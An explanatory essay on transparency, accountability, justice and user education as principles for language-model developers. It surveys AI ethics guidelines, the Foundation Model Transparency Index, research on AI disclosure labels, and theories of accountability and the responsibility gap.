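# Transparency, accountability, justice and user education as principles for deploying language models

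## What are the four principles, and where do they come from?

Governments, researchers and campaigners commonly demand that organisations that release language models be open about what they have made (transparency), answer for the harm it does (accountability), treat people fairly (justice) and teach people to use it well (user education). No founding text sets out exactly these four principles. Transparency, accountability and justice appear in most of the ethics guidelines that companies, governments and professional bodies wrote for artificial intelligence in the late 2010s, but education appears far less often.

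### Language models and the people around them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The developer trains the model on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good, and then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nobody writes the answers in advance, and even the developer cannot fully explain from those numbers why the model gave one answer rather than another.

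The developer is the organisation that trains a model and releases it. The European Union's AI Act calls this role the "provider". A deployer uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own work or service, as a bank does when it puts a chat assistant on its website. A user works or talks with the model directly. An affected person is anyone the output has consequences for, whether or not they use the model, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into a chatbot.

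### Principles, rules and commitments

A principle is a general statement of what ought to be respected, and it does not by itself tell anyone what to do in a particular case. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, a 1994 article on medical ethics, Beauchamp treats the difference between principles and rules as one of degree. Both guide action, but rules are more specific and narrower in scope. Principles support rules without logically entailing them, so someone has to fill in detail until the principle can settle a case, a process Beauchamp calls specification.

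Beauchamp's example is a doctor who also does research. She owes her present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge, and the principle of doing good does not settle which comes first. One specification of the principle bars her from using her own patients in her research. Another allows it if she tells them about her two roles and any conflict of interest. Both are faithful to the principle, but hospitals that adopted different ones would run quite differently. Beauchamp also holds that principles are not absolute. An obligation is firm, but a conflicting obligation can sometimes outweigh it.

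"People should know what they are dealing with" is a principle, while "A chat service must tell people that they are talking to a machine" is a rule. A commitment is a public statement by a named organisation that it will do a particular thing, and it binds only that organisation. For example, a company might announce that from next month its assistant will open every conversation by identifying itself as software.

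Transparency means making information about a model, its maker or its use available to people who can use it. Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another, called the forum, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, an auditor or sometimes the public. Justice is the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, with fair procedures and equal respect for different groups. User education is anything a developer or deployer does to help people understand a model's abilities and limits. It is easily confused with transparency, but a developer that publishes a two-hundred-page technical report becomes more transparent without educating most of its users.

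### Justice: from the hospital ward to AI

The principle of justice came into this field from medical research, which had a history of serious abuses. In 1974 the US Congress created a commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern experiments on human beings, and this led to the Belmont Report of 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services provides the full text on its page *Read the Belmont Report*. Researchers already had codes of conduct, starting with the one drafted for the Nuremberg trials, but the commission objected that the rules in such codes often failed to cover complex situations, sometimes contradicted one another and were hard to interpret. It wanted broader principles that people could use to write and criticise the rules, and it settled on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

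The commissioners used "justice" to refer to the question of who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on public wards served as the subjects, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers watched syphilis run its course in disadvantaged rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. The commission therefore wanted reviewers to check whether investigators were picking people merely because they were easy to find or manipulate. It also recognized that the overall distribution of benefits and burdens can follow an unjust social pattern even when every researcher treats every subject fairly. The commissioners listed five familiar ways to define a just share (equal shares, need, effort, contribution, merit) and did not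 choose among them. That question was still open when people later wrote "justice" into AI guidelines.

The commission also came close to the idea of user education. It divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and made investigators responsible for checking that subjects understood the facts as well as for providing them.

In the same decade, Beauchamp and James Childress wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which gave medicine its standard list of principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence and justice. Beauchamp conceded that autonomy and justice were newer to medical ethics than the other two. Thomas Percival, the British physician who wrote the first developed account of health care ethics in 1803, thought patients lost their right to the truth when it might harm them.

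### Transparency and accountability: the added principle

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that the four principles from medicine covered much of their content. The medical principles left out one demand found in all six sets, that people should be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone to account for them. This demand went by various names, including "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility".

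Floridi and Cowls called this fifth principle explicability. It covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They thought AI needed this principle because a small fraction of humanity builds systems that are changing the lives of almost everyone else, and few other people can see how those systems operate. They also thought it supported the other four principles. People need to understand a system to tell whether it does good or harm, and to decide sensibly whether to hand a decision over to it. Justice requires knowing whom to hold responsible when something goes badly wrong.

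Coghlan, Leins and colleagues (2023), in *To chat or bot to chat*, applied the framework to mental-health chatbots and divided explicability into transparency and accountability. Using one word for both is awkward, because an engineer can explain how a system works even when nobody answers for it. They wanted transparency because users, and sometimes experts, do not know how the technology works, and accountability because it can be unclear who is legally and ethically liable when it fails.

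### How much the guidelines agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried to collect every list of AI principles. They searched four web pages that list such documents, checked the first 200 results of six Google searches, followed up references in the documents they found, and watched for new publications until 23 April 2019. They found 84 documents in five languages, tagged every passage that stated an ethical principle, and grouped the tags under eleven headings. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73 (87%), justice and fairness in 68 (81%), and responsibility, which for them includes accountability, in 60 (71%).

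The percentages partly reflect how broad the headings are, so they suggest more agreement than there was. A document counted towards transparency whether its writers asked for explainable algorithms or only for "communication". Justice covered bias, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision. Jobin and colleagues read the passages closely and found that the writers disagreed about what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to carry it out. Some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limitations or its investors. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes. Companies also wrote much about fairness and bias but noticeably less about discrimination, which can lead to lawsuits. Responsibility and accountability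 were "rarely defined". Writers assigned them variously to developers, designers, institutions or "industry", and disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be held accountable.

The sample is skewed toward the United States and the United Kingdom, which together produced more than a third of the documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

This review has no separate heading for education, but mentions it under other principles as a way to build trust, strengthen people's autonomy or make them aware of their rights. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compares 22 major guidelines and counts education separately. Hagendorff, who thinks such guidelines seldom change what engineers do, found public awareness and education about AI in 8 of them, compared with 18 for fairness and justice, 17 for accountability and 16 for transparency. An issue counted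 only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, except in the shortest guidelines. The sample is small and limited to English. It also includes four annual reports from one institute and two versions of one engineering document, so the 22 guidelines are not all independent of one another.

Education may trail partly because teaching the public is not a technical problem. Hagendorff noticed that the most popular principles are ones for which engineers have, or hope to have, a technical remedy, such as software that measures bias. This cannot be the whole explanation, because "common good, sustainability, well-being" scored 16 in the same table and no software measures the common good. Most guideline writers may also have had organisations in mind as the users of AI, and expected them to train their own people. Consistent with this, *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United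 Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) recommended that the UN adopt ethical principles together with an education programme for its staff.

### One text with all four, and what the four leave out

All four principles appear together in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the General Conference adopted in November 2021 and member states apply voluntarily. It has separate headings for fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, and awareness and literacy. Under the last heading, the purpose of education is to let people make informed decisions about their use of AI and to protect them from undue influence. Governments, intergovernmental organisations, civil society, universities, the media, community leaders and the private sector share responsibility for this education, so a developer could reasonably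 conclude that someone else would start.

UNESCO's list has ten principles, however, and the other six include some that most people would put near the top.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, of 84 | Hagendorff, of 22 | Nearest heading in UNESCO's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 16 (73%) | Transparency and explainability |
| Justice, fairness | 68 (81%) | 18 (82%) | Fairness and non-discrimination |
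| Accountability, responsibility | 60 (71%) | 17 (77%) | Responsibility and accountability |
| Education | no heading | 8 (36%) | Awareness and literacy |
| Safety, avoiding harm | 60 (71%) | 16 (73%) | Safety and security; proportionality and do no harm |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 18 (82%) | Right to privacy, and data protection |
| Autonomy | 34 (40%) | 7 (32%) | Human oversight and determination |

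The four principles leave out safety and privacy, although safety is as common as accountability in Jobin and colleagues' count and privacy ties for first place in Hagendorff's. A developer that published every test result, named the executive responsible, served all groups equally well and ran excellent tutorials could reasonably claim to have met all four principles, even if its model gave any customer working instructions for a poison.

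Transparency, accountability and user education are largely about how a developer deals with other people, and do not specify which harms it must avoid. Jobin and colleagues cite an argument that transparency is not strictly an ethical principle, only a condition that helps or hinders other principles. Much the same is true of accountability, because whoever holds a developer to account needs a standard to judge by, and of user education, because it requires knowing what people should watch for. Justice is the only one of the four that supplies its own standard. Other standards have to come from principles outside the four, especially safety and privacy.

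Coghlan and colleagues preferred five principles to a longer set because people can remember five, and because some principles cover others, as avoiding harm covers safety. The four principles here do not include avoiding harm, so they cannot cover safety in that way. The omitted principles can also conflict with those on the list. For example, UNESCO accepts that privacy, safety and security may limit how much transparency is appropriate.

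### Principles written for narrower machines

Most of these documents predate the public chatbot and were written largely with single-purpose systems in mind, such as those that score loan applications. The principles can be applied to such a system in specific ways. The lender can tell an applicant why the system refused the loan, an auditor can compare refusal rates between groups, and the staff who operate the system can take a course on it.

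The same general-purpose language model may draft a student's essay, sort a recruiter's CVs and discuss somebody's chest pains. UNESCO wants whoever chooses an AI method to show that it is proportionate to "a given legitimate aim", but the developer of a general-purpose model has no single aim to assess it against. The developer also has no single decision to explain and no fixed population across which to compare outcomes. Responsibility is spread across the developer, perhaps thousands of deployers, and users who do things that neither the developer nor the deployers planned. The maker of a therapy chatbot knows that some of its users will be ill, but people can take the same troubles to a general assistant.

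In *Ethical Issues in Large Language Models*, presented in 2024, Laakso, Kemell and Nurminen concluded that no new principles are needed. They collected 434 ethical issues from 116 papers, sorted them into 39 categories, and found that all of them fit under the seven requirements of the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they took many of their search terms from the same seven requirements, which made papers about a wholly unfamiliar kind of problem less likely to come up. Still, the conclusion is believable for the issues they list, since bias, for example, is the same kind of problem when it comes from a chatbot.

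According to Laakso and colleagues, AI now has different users and uses. Organisations used to run AI systems, and private individuals mostly received the results. Now anyone can use a chatbot, with no technical knowledge and no employer to train them. That makes user education harder to treat as an afterthought. It also makes it harder to decide who should do the specification that Beauchamp describes. A developer can say what fairness or openness requires of its model in general, and a hospital or bank can say what it requires in a particular use. But when someone uses the developer's own chatbot directly, no such organisation is there to say what the principles require in that use.

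## What must a developer disclose for its language model to be transparent?

Transparency can mean disclosing how a developer made and tested a model, why the model gave a particular answer, or that the words come from a machine. These differ in difficulty. Developers know how they made their models and could publish far more about it than they do. Nobody can fully explain a particular answer, but telling people that they are dealing with a machine takes only one line of text.

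### Who needs to know what

Information about how a model was made and tested is mainly for people with some expertise. A researcher who sees a high test score needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, because the model may be repeating answers from that data. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know where each one fails. A novelist may want to know whether the developer trained the model on her books.

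An explanation of a particular answer matters most to the people who act on that answer or are affected by it. A user wants to know whether to believe the answer. If a recruiter enters a job applicant's CV into a chatbot and then rejects her, she wants to know why so that she can contest the decision.

People who read a text or join a conversation may need to know that AI is involved so they can decide how much to check and how much to confide. A developer can disclose this in its own chatbot, but once someone pastes the text into an email or a newspaper article, it is mostly up to that person to disclose its source.

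*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of disclosure and reported whether a tool they used offered each one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the importance ratings exceeded the percentage of people who said the disclosure was available by an average of 35 points for users, 22 for policy people and 17 for builders. The three groups gave similar importance ratings, so the difference comes from what they thought was available.

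The gap therefore partly reflects differences in awareness. Everyone can open the same privacy policies, yet 80% of builders and only 66% of users reported that privacy information was available. Only 29% of users knew of system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with their models, compared with 73% of builders, so publishing these reports does little for most users. The calculation also leaves out people who answered "don't know", and 121 of the 400 did not know whether independent audits were available.

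The disclosures users want also depend on what they are doing. For an everyday question, 12% of users put a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful disclosures, compared with 44% for a health question.

### A condition for other values

*The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009), which Jobin and colleagues cite, argues that transparency is not strictly an ethical principle. Much disclosure has no moral weight, as when a computer notifies its owner of new email. Disclosure becomes ethically important through its relation to other principles, and Turilli and Floridi describe two such relations. Some principles depend on information, since nobody can give informed consent or hold a company accountable without knowing certain facts. Others, such as privacy and copyright, restrict the flow of information, and a company supports them by publishing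 the restrictions it applies.

Turilli and Floridi call transparency a "pro-ethical condition". It normally supports ethical principles, but it can damage them if the information disclosed is false, partial or excessive. One of their examples is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after publishing misleading accounts.

They also want organisations to disclose how they produced the information they publish. Financial statements are little use for judging a firm's conduct unless the reader knows how the accountants collected and interpreted the figures. Similarly, a developer that reports a score of 90% on a safety test discloses little unless it explains who chose the questions and what counted as a pass.

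This view fits information about making and testing well. A developer that admitted to training its model on pirated books would become more transparent but no more just. The view fits less well when a company must disclose that a person is talking to a machine. Suppose a company lets a lonely man believe for a year that his pen friend is human, and he enjoys every letter. Many people would think that the company had wronged him even if he came to no other harm, because deceiving people disrespects their ability to decide for themselves. Turilli and Floridi could reply that the company wronged him by being dishonest, and that disclosure matters here only because honesty requires it. That seems right, but the company then owes him the disclosure whatever its consequences, so it makes little practical difference whether transparency counts as a condition or a principle.

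A more serious difficulty is that the organisations deciding what to disclose have an interest in the result. Turilli and Floridi reject both full disclosure and total secrecy, and want organisations to weigh each disclosure case by case. But Hedfeld (2026), in *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics*, argues that competition can make selective secrecy a rational strategy, because a firm that publishes its methods takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid. Outsiders therefore have good reason to draw up a fixed list of what developers should disclose, even though no list suits every purpose.

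### What the main documents reveal and omit

A model card is a short document, usually published with the model, that covers its intended uses, test results and known limits. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking. Large developers are not reliably better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that many publish a model card or technical report without basic facts such as the model's size and architecture. For Llama 4, Meta reported the type of chip it used and the total hours of computation, but not the number of chips.

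System cards are generally longer and concentrate on risks. Readers are most likely to learn from them what dangerous abilities the developer tested for and what safeguards it added. They usually contain much less about training data, and outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. Of the 13 companies, 12 published results on what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks because good test results sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

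The title "system card" does not guarantee any particular content. In its GPT-4 card, OpenAI described how it used reviewers and automated classifiers to catch misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned the people responsible. Its card for the later o3 model included far less about enforcement. A card also describes a model at one moment, and developers keep changing their models and products after publishing it.

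The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a training-data summary, which is an overview of where the data came from. It can show whether a developer used licensed material, its own users' conversations or text generated by other models. But *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that a developer that names Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has not revealed which pages it selected or how it altered them. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model and the proportion it drew from each, but its reports on later versions give only broad descriptions or proportions by category. Those are too general for an author to find out whether her book was included, or for a researcher to check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

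The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before each conversation, out of the user's sight. It might give the assistant a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. Publishing it lets users see, for example, whether the company has told the model to favour its own products. It does not reveal the habits that the model acquired in training, which affect its answers even when the prompt is empty, or the prompts that thousands of deployers write for their own services. In the 2025 Index, a company could earn the point for disclosing its system prompt by publishing the default prompt for a single product. In Smith and colleagues' survey, system prompts were among the largest gaps for users, builders and policy people, even though they are easy to publish.

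### Why a model cannot fully explain itself

None of these documents explains why a model gave a particular answer, so a user might ask the model itself. Suppose a recruiter asks why it preferred one candidate to another. The model generates its explanation like any other text, by predicting words that fit the conversation, so the explanation need not match the calculation behind the recommendation. Explanations of hiring decisions usually mention experience and qualifications, so the model is likely to mention them too, even if the candidate's name made the difference.

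Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model processes them as it writes the answer, so they can affect it. But every word of both comes from a very large number of internal calculations that never appear as text. The written steps can therefore leave out something the model relied on, or include a step that made no difference to the result. Some developers also hide the steps or show users only a summary.

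The recruiter can partly test the explanation by changing only the candidate's name and running the comparison many times. If the recommendation tends to change with the name, an explanation that mentioned only experience was incomplete. Specialists have tools that chart which parts of an input influenced an output, but Smith and colleagues cite a study in which such charts gave data scientists a false sense of security.

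Under Turilli and Floridi's definition, information must be true, so a fluent but false explanation discloses nothing. Most users may get more from other disclosures, such as a cited source, which they can check without understanding the model. For an everyday question, every group in Smith and colleagues' survey chose sources, an explanation and an indication of confidence most often. The gap among users was especially large for the indication of confidence, at 55 points.

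### What developers disclose: the 2025 Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is the most detailed measure of what developers disclose. Foundation models include language models as well as other systems, such as the image generator Midjourney. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects.

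Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models as of May 2025, and seven agreed. The team compiled reports on six others from public material, with help from an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on an average of eight. Two people then independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing in 89.4% of cases and settling the rest by discussion. The companies could challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

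The final mean was 40.69 out of 100.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | Index team |
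| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | new | Index team |

Companies were least transparent about the properties of their training data, meaning its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders could inspect or recreate it. On average, they earned 15% of the available points on this topic, compared with 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power and its environmental cost, 29% for the models' impact and 31% for how they acquired their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Ten companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, so outsiders cannot tell how much memorization raised those results.

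Companies were much more open about their rules for customers and the terms of release, earning 69% of the points for each. All 13 published terms of use, which help a company defend itself in court.

Competition and copyright lawsuits give developers reasons for secrecy, but they cannot fully explain it, since IBM earned all 34 points for resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends heavily on a company's own choices. A company's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. A bank that builds a service on a model takes on some of the model's risks and may insist on details before it signs, so IBM can use openness as a selling point, whereas few consumers choose a chatbot for its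 data documentation. This is consistent with Hedfeld's view that firms respond to their incentives.

Every point has the same weight, so publishing a change log counts for as much as revealing the size of the training data. A company can sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier who has it. A point means only that the company disclosed something specific enough, not that it behaved well. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. They could reveal things that outsiders could not have found, though companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive in general.

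### Has transparency declined?

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, but these scores are not directly comparable because the method changed each time. In 2023 the Index team used only public information. In 2024 it asked the companies for reports, and they revealed new information on about 17 indicators each. These disclosures account for much of the rise.

For 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, adapted another 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Some are deliberately stricter than before. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation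 Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the nine companies that appear in both years averaged about 49 in 2025. Those nine fell by only five or six points on average, roughly a third of the overall drop of 17, though this comparison still uses scores on different indicators. The average also combines large losses and gains, with Meta and Mistral losing 66 points between them and IBM and Writer gaining 47.

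However, some of the decline in disclosure is real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training. Meta, which published a technical report for Llama 2, did not publish one for Llama 4.

Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying the same 24 from the 2025 Index to old and new models. They examined 41 releases whose weights anyone can download, and looked only at what the developers disclosed about the main stage of training. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. An unchanged total can also be misleading. Two successive versions of OLMo, an unusually open model, both scored 17, but the newer one had gained three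 disclosures and lost three others.

An AI model did the first round of scoring for this audit, and both researchers then checked every score. The audit covers only a selection of models and leaves out closed ones such as ChatGPT. Within those limits, it is better evidence of backsliding than the Index's averages, because its standard stayed the same. It also shows that developers can let people download a model without documenting it well. The 27 models released without substantial access to their training code and data averaged 5.19 out of 24, compared with 16.07 for the 14 released with it. Some of that difference follows from the definitions, because several indicators cover code and data.

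The Index does not appear to have a 2026 edition yet. The closest equivalent is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations but only assesses how well they publicly document their models' effects. It describes progress as uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern confidential disclosure. Regulators can use confidential reports, but they are of no use to researchers, novelists and job applicants, who cannot read them.

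### What happens when people know that AI wrote it

Labels are the simplest form of disclosure, and some people hope they will make readers more critical. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested this with messages about public policies. Participants saw a message labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled at all. The messages shifted people's views of the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

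Other experiments have found a penalty for disclosing AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human author was an expert. In another, participants thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. A third found that disclosure made very little difference when the message matched the reader's personality. This last result is worrying if it holds up, because readers might most want a warning about messages tailored to them.

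Labels seem to have a more consistent effect on trust in the person who used the AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) compared people and firms that disclosed their use of AI with others that did not, across a range of tasks. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% after they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. The effect persisted among people who knew AI well and used it often.

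These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues. A reader can judge an argument about tax policy on its merits, whoever wrote it, but a student who receives a grade relies on the professor's judgement and may feel cheated to learn that some of it came from a machine.

The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects how readers respond. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment on news articles in which trust, as measured by questionnaires, and willingness to subscribe fell when the disclosure was detailed but not when it was a single line. Both versions led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a single line with more information on demand. The fall in trust is not necessarily a bad result, since a reader who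 trusts an article a little less and looks up its sources is using the disclosure as intended.

The trust people lose by disclosing their AI use gives writers, designers and professors a reason to keep quiet about it. But secrecy is risky, because Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that people lose even more trust when someone else reveals their AI use. According to the University of Arizona, it is still unclear whether this penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

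## Who answers for harm done by a language model?

A developer is accountable for harm done by its language model only if someone can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. A developer could publish every detail of a model without anyone having that power. The people who can best see how a developer behaves mostly work for it or need its permission to investigate. Courts can hold it liable, but they usually become involved only after the harm has occurred.

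### What it means to be accountable

Much recent work on AI borrows the idea of a forum from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union. Bovens says the forum must also be able to question the actor, the party that owes the account.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chat assistant wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and a regulator demands an explanation. The chain has to say how it tested the assistant and why it thought those tests were enough. The regulator can ask for the results, decide that the testing was careless and fine the chain. None of this happens if the chain just publishes a statement about how seriously it takes safety, because the statement is addressed to nobody in particular and nobody can question it. Bovens does not count such statements as accountability. He does not count transparency either,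 because disclosure gives information to a forum, such as the regulator, but does not ensure that any forum examines it.

Some scholars think accountability only requires an actor to report and debate its conduct. Bovens thought the possibility of consequences was also essential, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum the actor answers to need not punish anyone, or even have the legal power to do so. In many countries ombudsmen cannot impose penalties, yet they can be very effective at securing redress, and bad publicity can end an official's career. On this definition, a journalist can be a forum, and so can an outside assessor of an AI company whose only power is to publish criticism.

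Public bodies answer to several forums, such as parliaments, courts, auditors, professional associations and interest groups. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes, because each forum wants different information and applies different standards. AI companies face a similar problem. A court may ask whether a company misled a customer, while a safety evaluator asks whether its next model could help someone attack a power grid, and the company needs different evidence to answer each question.

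Responsibility is a looser idea than accountability. It can mean that someone caused a harm, had a duty to prevent it or cares about the outcome. *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) treats responsibility as internally motivated and accountability as externally motivated. An engineer who worries about a model's mistakes feels responsible for them, but she is accountable only if somebody can call on her to explain them. According to Bovens, languages including French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not yet separate it from "responsibility", which may be one reason international guidelines so often conflate the two.

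Liability here mainly means the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish accountable parties, who answer for harm, from liable parties, who compensate for it. A company can compensate people without answering to them, for example by settling a lawsuit without admitting anything or explaining what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay overlooks much of what is useful about responsibility, including the duty to answer.

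### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over important tasks, there would be more and more harm that nobody answered for. She described four barriers to accountability, and in 2022 Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues applied them to machine learning.

She called one barrier "many hands". If the pharmacy's assistant gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the developer's training data, the tests the developer chose, the software another firm built around the model, or the pharmacy's instructions to it. Each company can blame the others. Developers also make general-purpose models without knowing every use, so it can be hard to say whether the developer failed to state the model's limits or the pharmacy ignored them. The problem also exists within a single team. One of the eight people Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed about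 three Finnish healthcare projects said, "We developers are all responsible," which does not tell a patient whom to ask.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to what they did. The last is the fairest, but it requires the forum to reconstruct who did what, so courts often choose the organisation. This works well when the harm comes from one company, but less well when it involves three or four. Cooper and colleagues think investigators could still trace many such harms, especially if auditors examined each stage of development instead of only the finished system.

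"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability when people treat errors as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a very good model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers can dismiss any missed tumour as one of the expected 6%. But people chose to release the system at that level of accuracy and chose what would happen to the patients it failed. Once a good method exists for catching a kind of error, that error no longer counts as unavoidable, and a developer that does not use the method looks negligent. The same applies to false statements by language models, since a company can often add a search of reliable documents or keep the model away from questions it answers badly.

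Blaming the computer itself is also a mistake. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. People make this mistake more easily with a chatbot because it writes "I" and apologises. Companies can also wrongly blame chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a company may be unable to reproduce a harmful answer, but it decided how much randomness to allow.

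Nissenbaum's remaining barrier, ownership without liability, stems less from the technology than the other three do, and more from contracts and lobbying. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but deny liability for them in terms that customers accept with a click. Cooper and colleagues add that companies cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits and shift blame to their users. The industry also persuaded the US Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation.

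None of them is fixed. Many machine-learning researchers treated discrimination by their systems as a fault they ought to correct, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable bug because their data reflect a long history of discrimination. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that a profession can change what it accepts as an excuse. The example shows that expectations can change, but trying to correct a fault does not oblige a researcher to explain it to the people it harmed.

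### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought someone was usually to blame, but that computers made it harder to tell who. Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines do.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that it is unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. In his example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

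No manual can fully describe how a machine that learns will behave. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his firm loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Nobody could have removed such errors in advance either, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to bear responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap. Society can either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

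Unlike the lift, most language models do not rewrite themselves during a conversation, but the argument still applies to them in part. Matthias also pointed out that a neural network, the kind of program behind language models, does not store its knowledge as a list of facts and rules that an engineer can read and correct. A developer who has tested a model on a million questions may still be unable to predict its output for the next one.

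Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replies that a responsibility gap would result from human choices, not from a machine's complexity. She separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one: releasing a machine that nobody can predict or control, and accepting that nobody answers for it. Nothing about the machine forces people to make the second decision. Engineers, funders, regulators, customers and the public all influence which machines come into use and on what terms.

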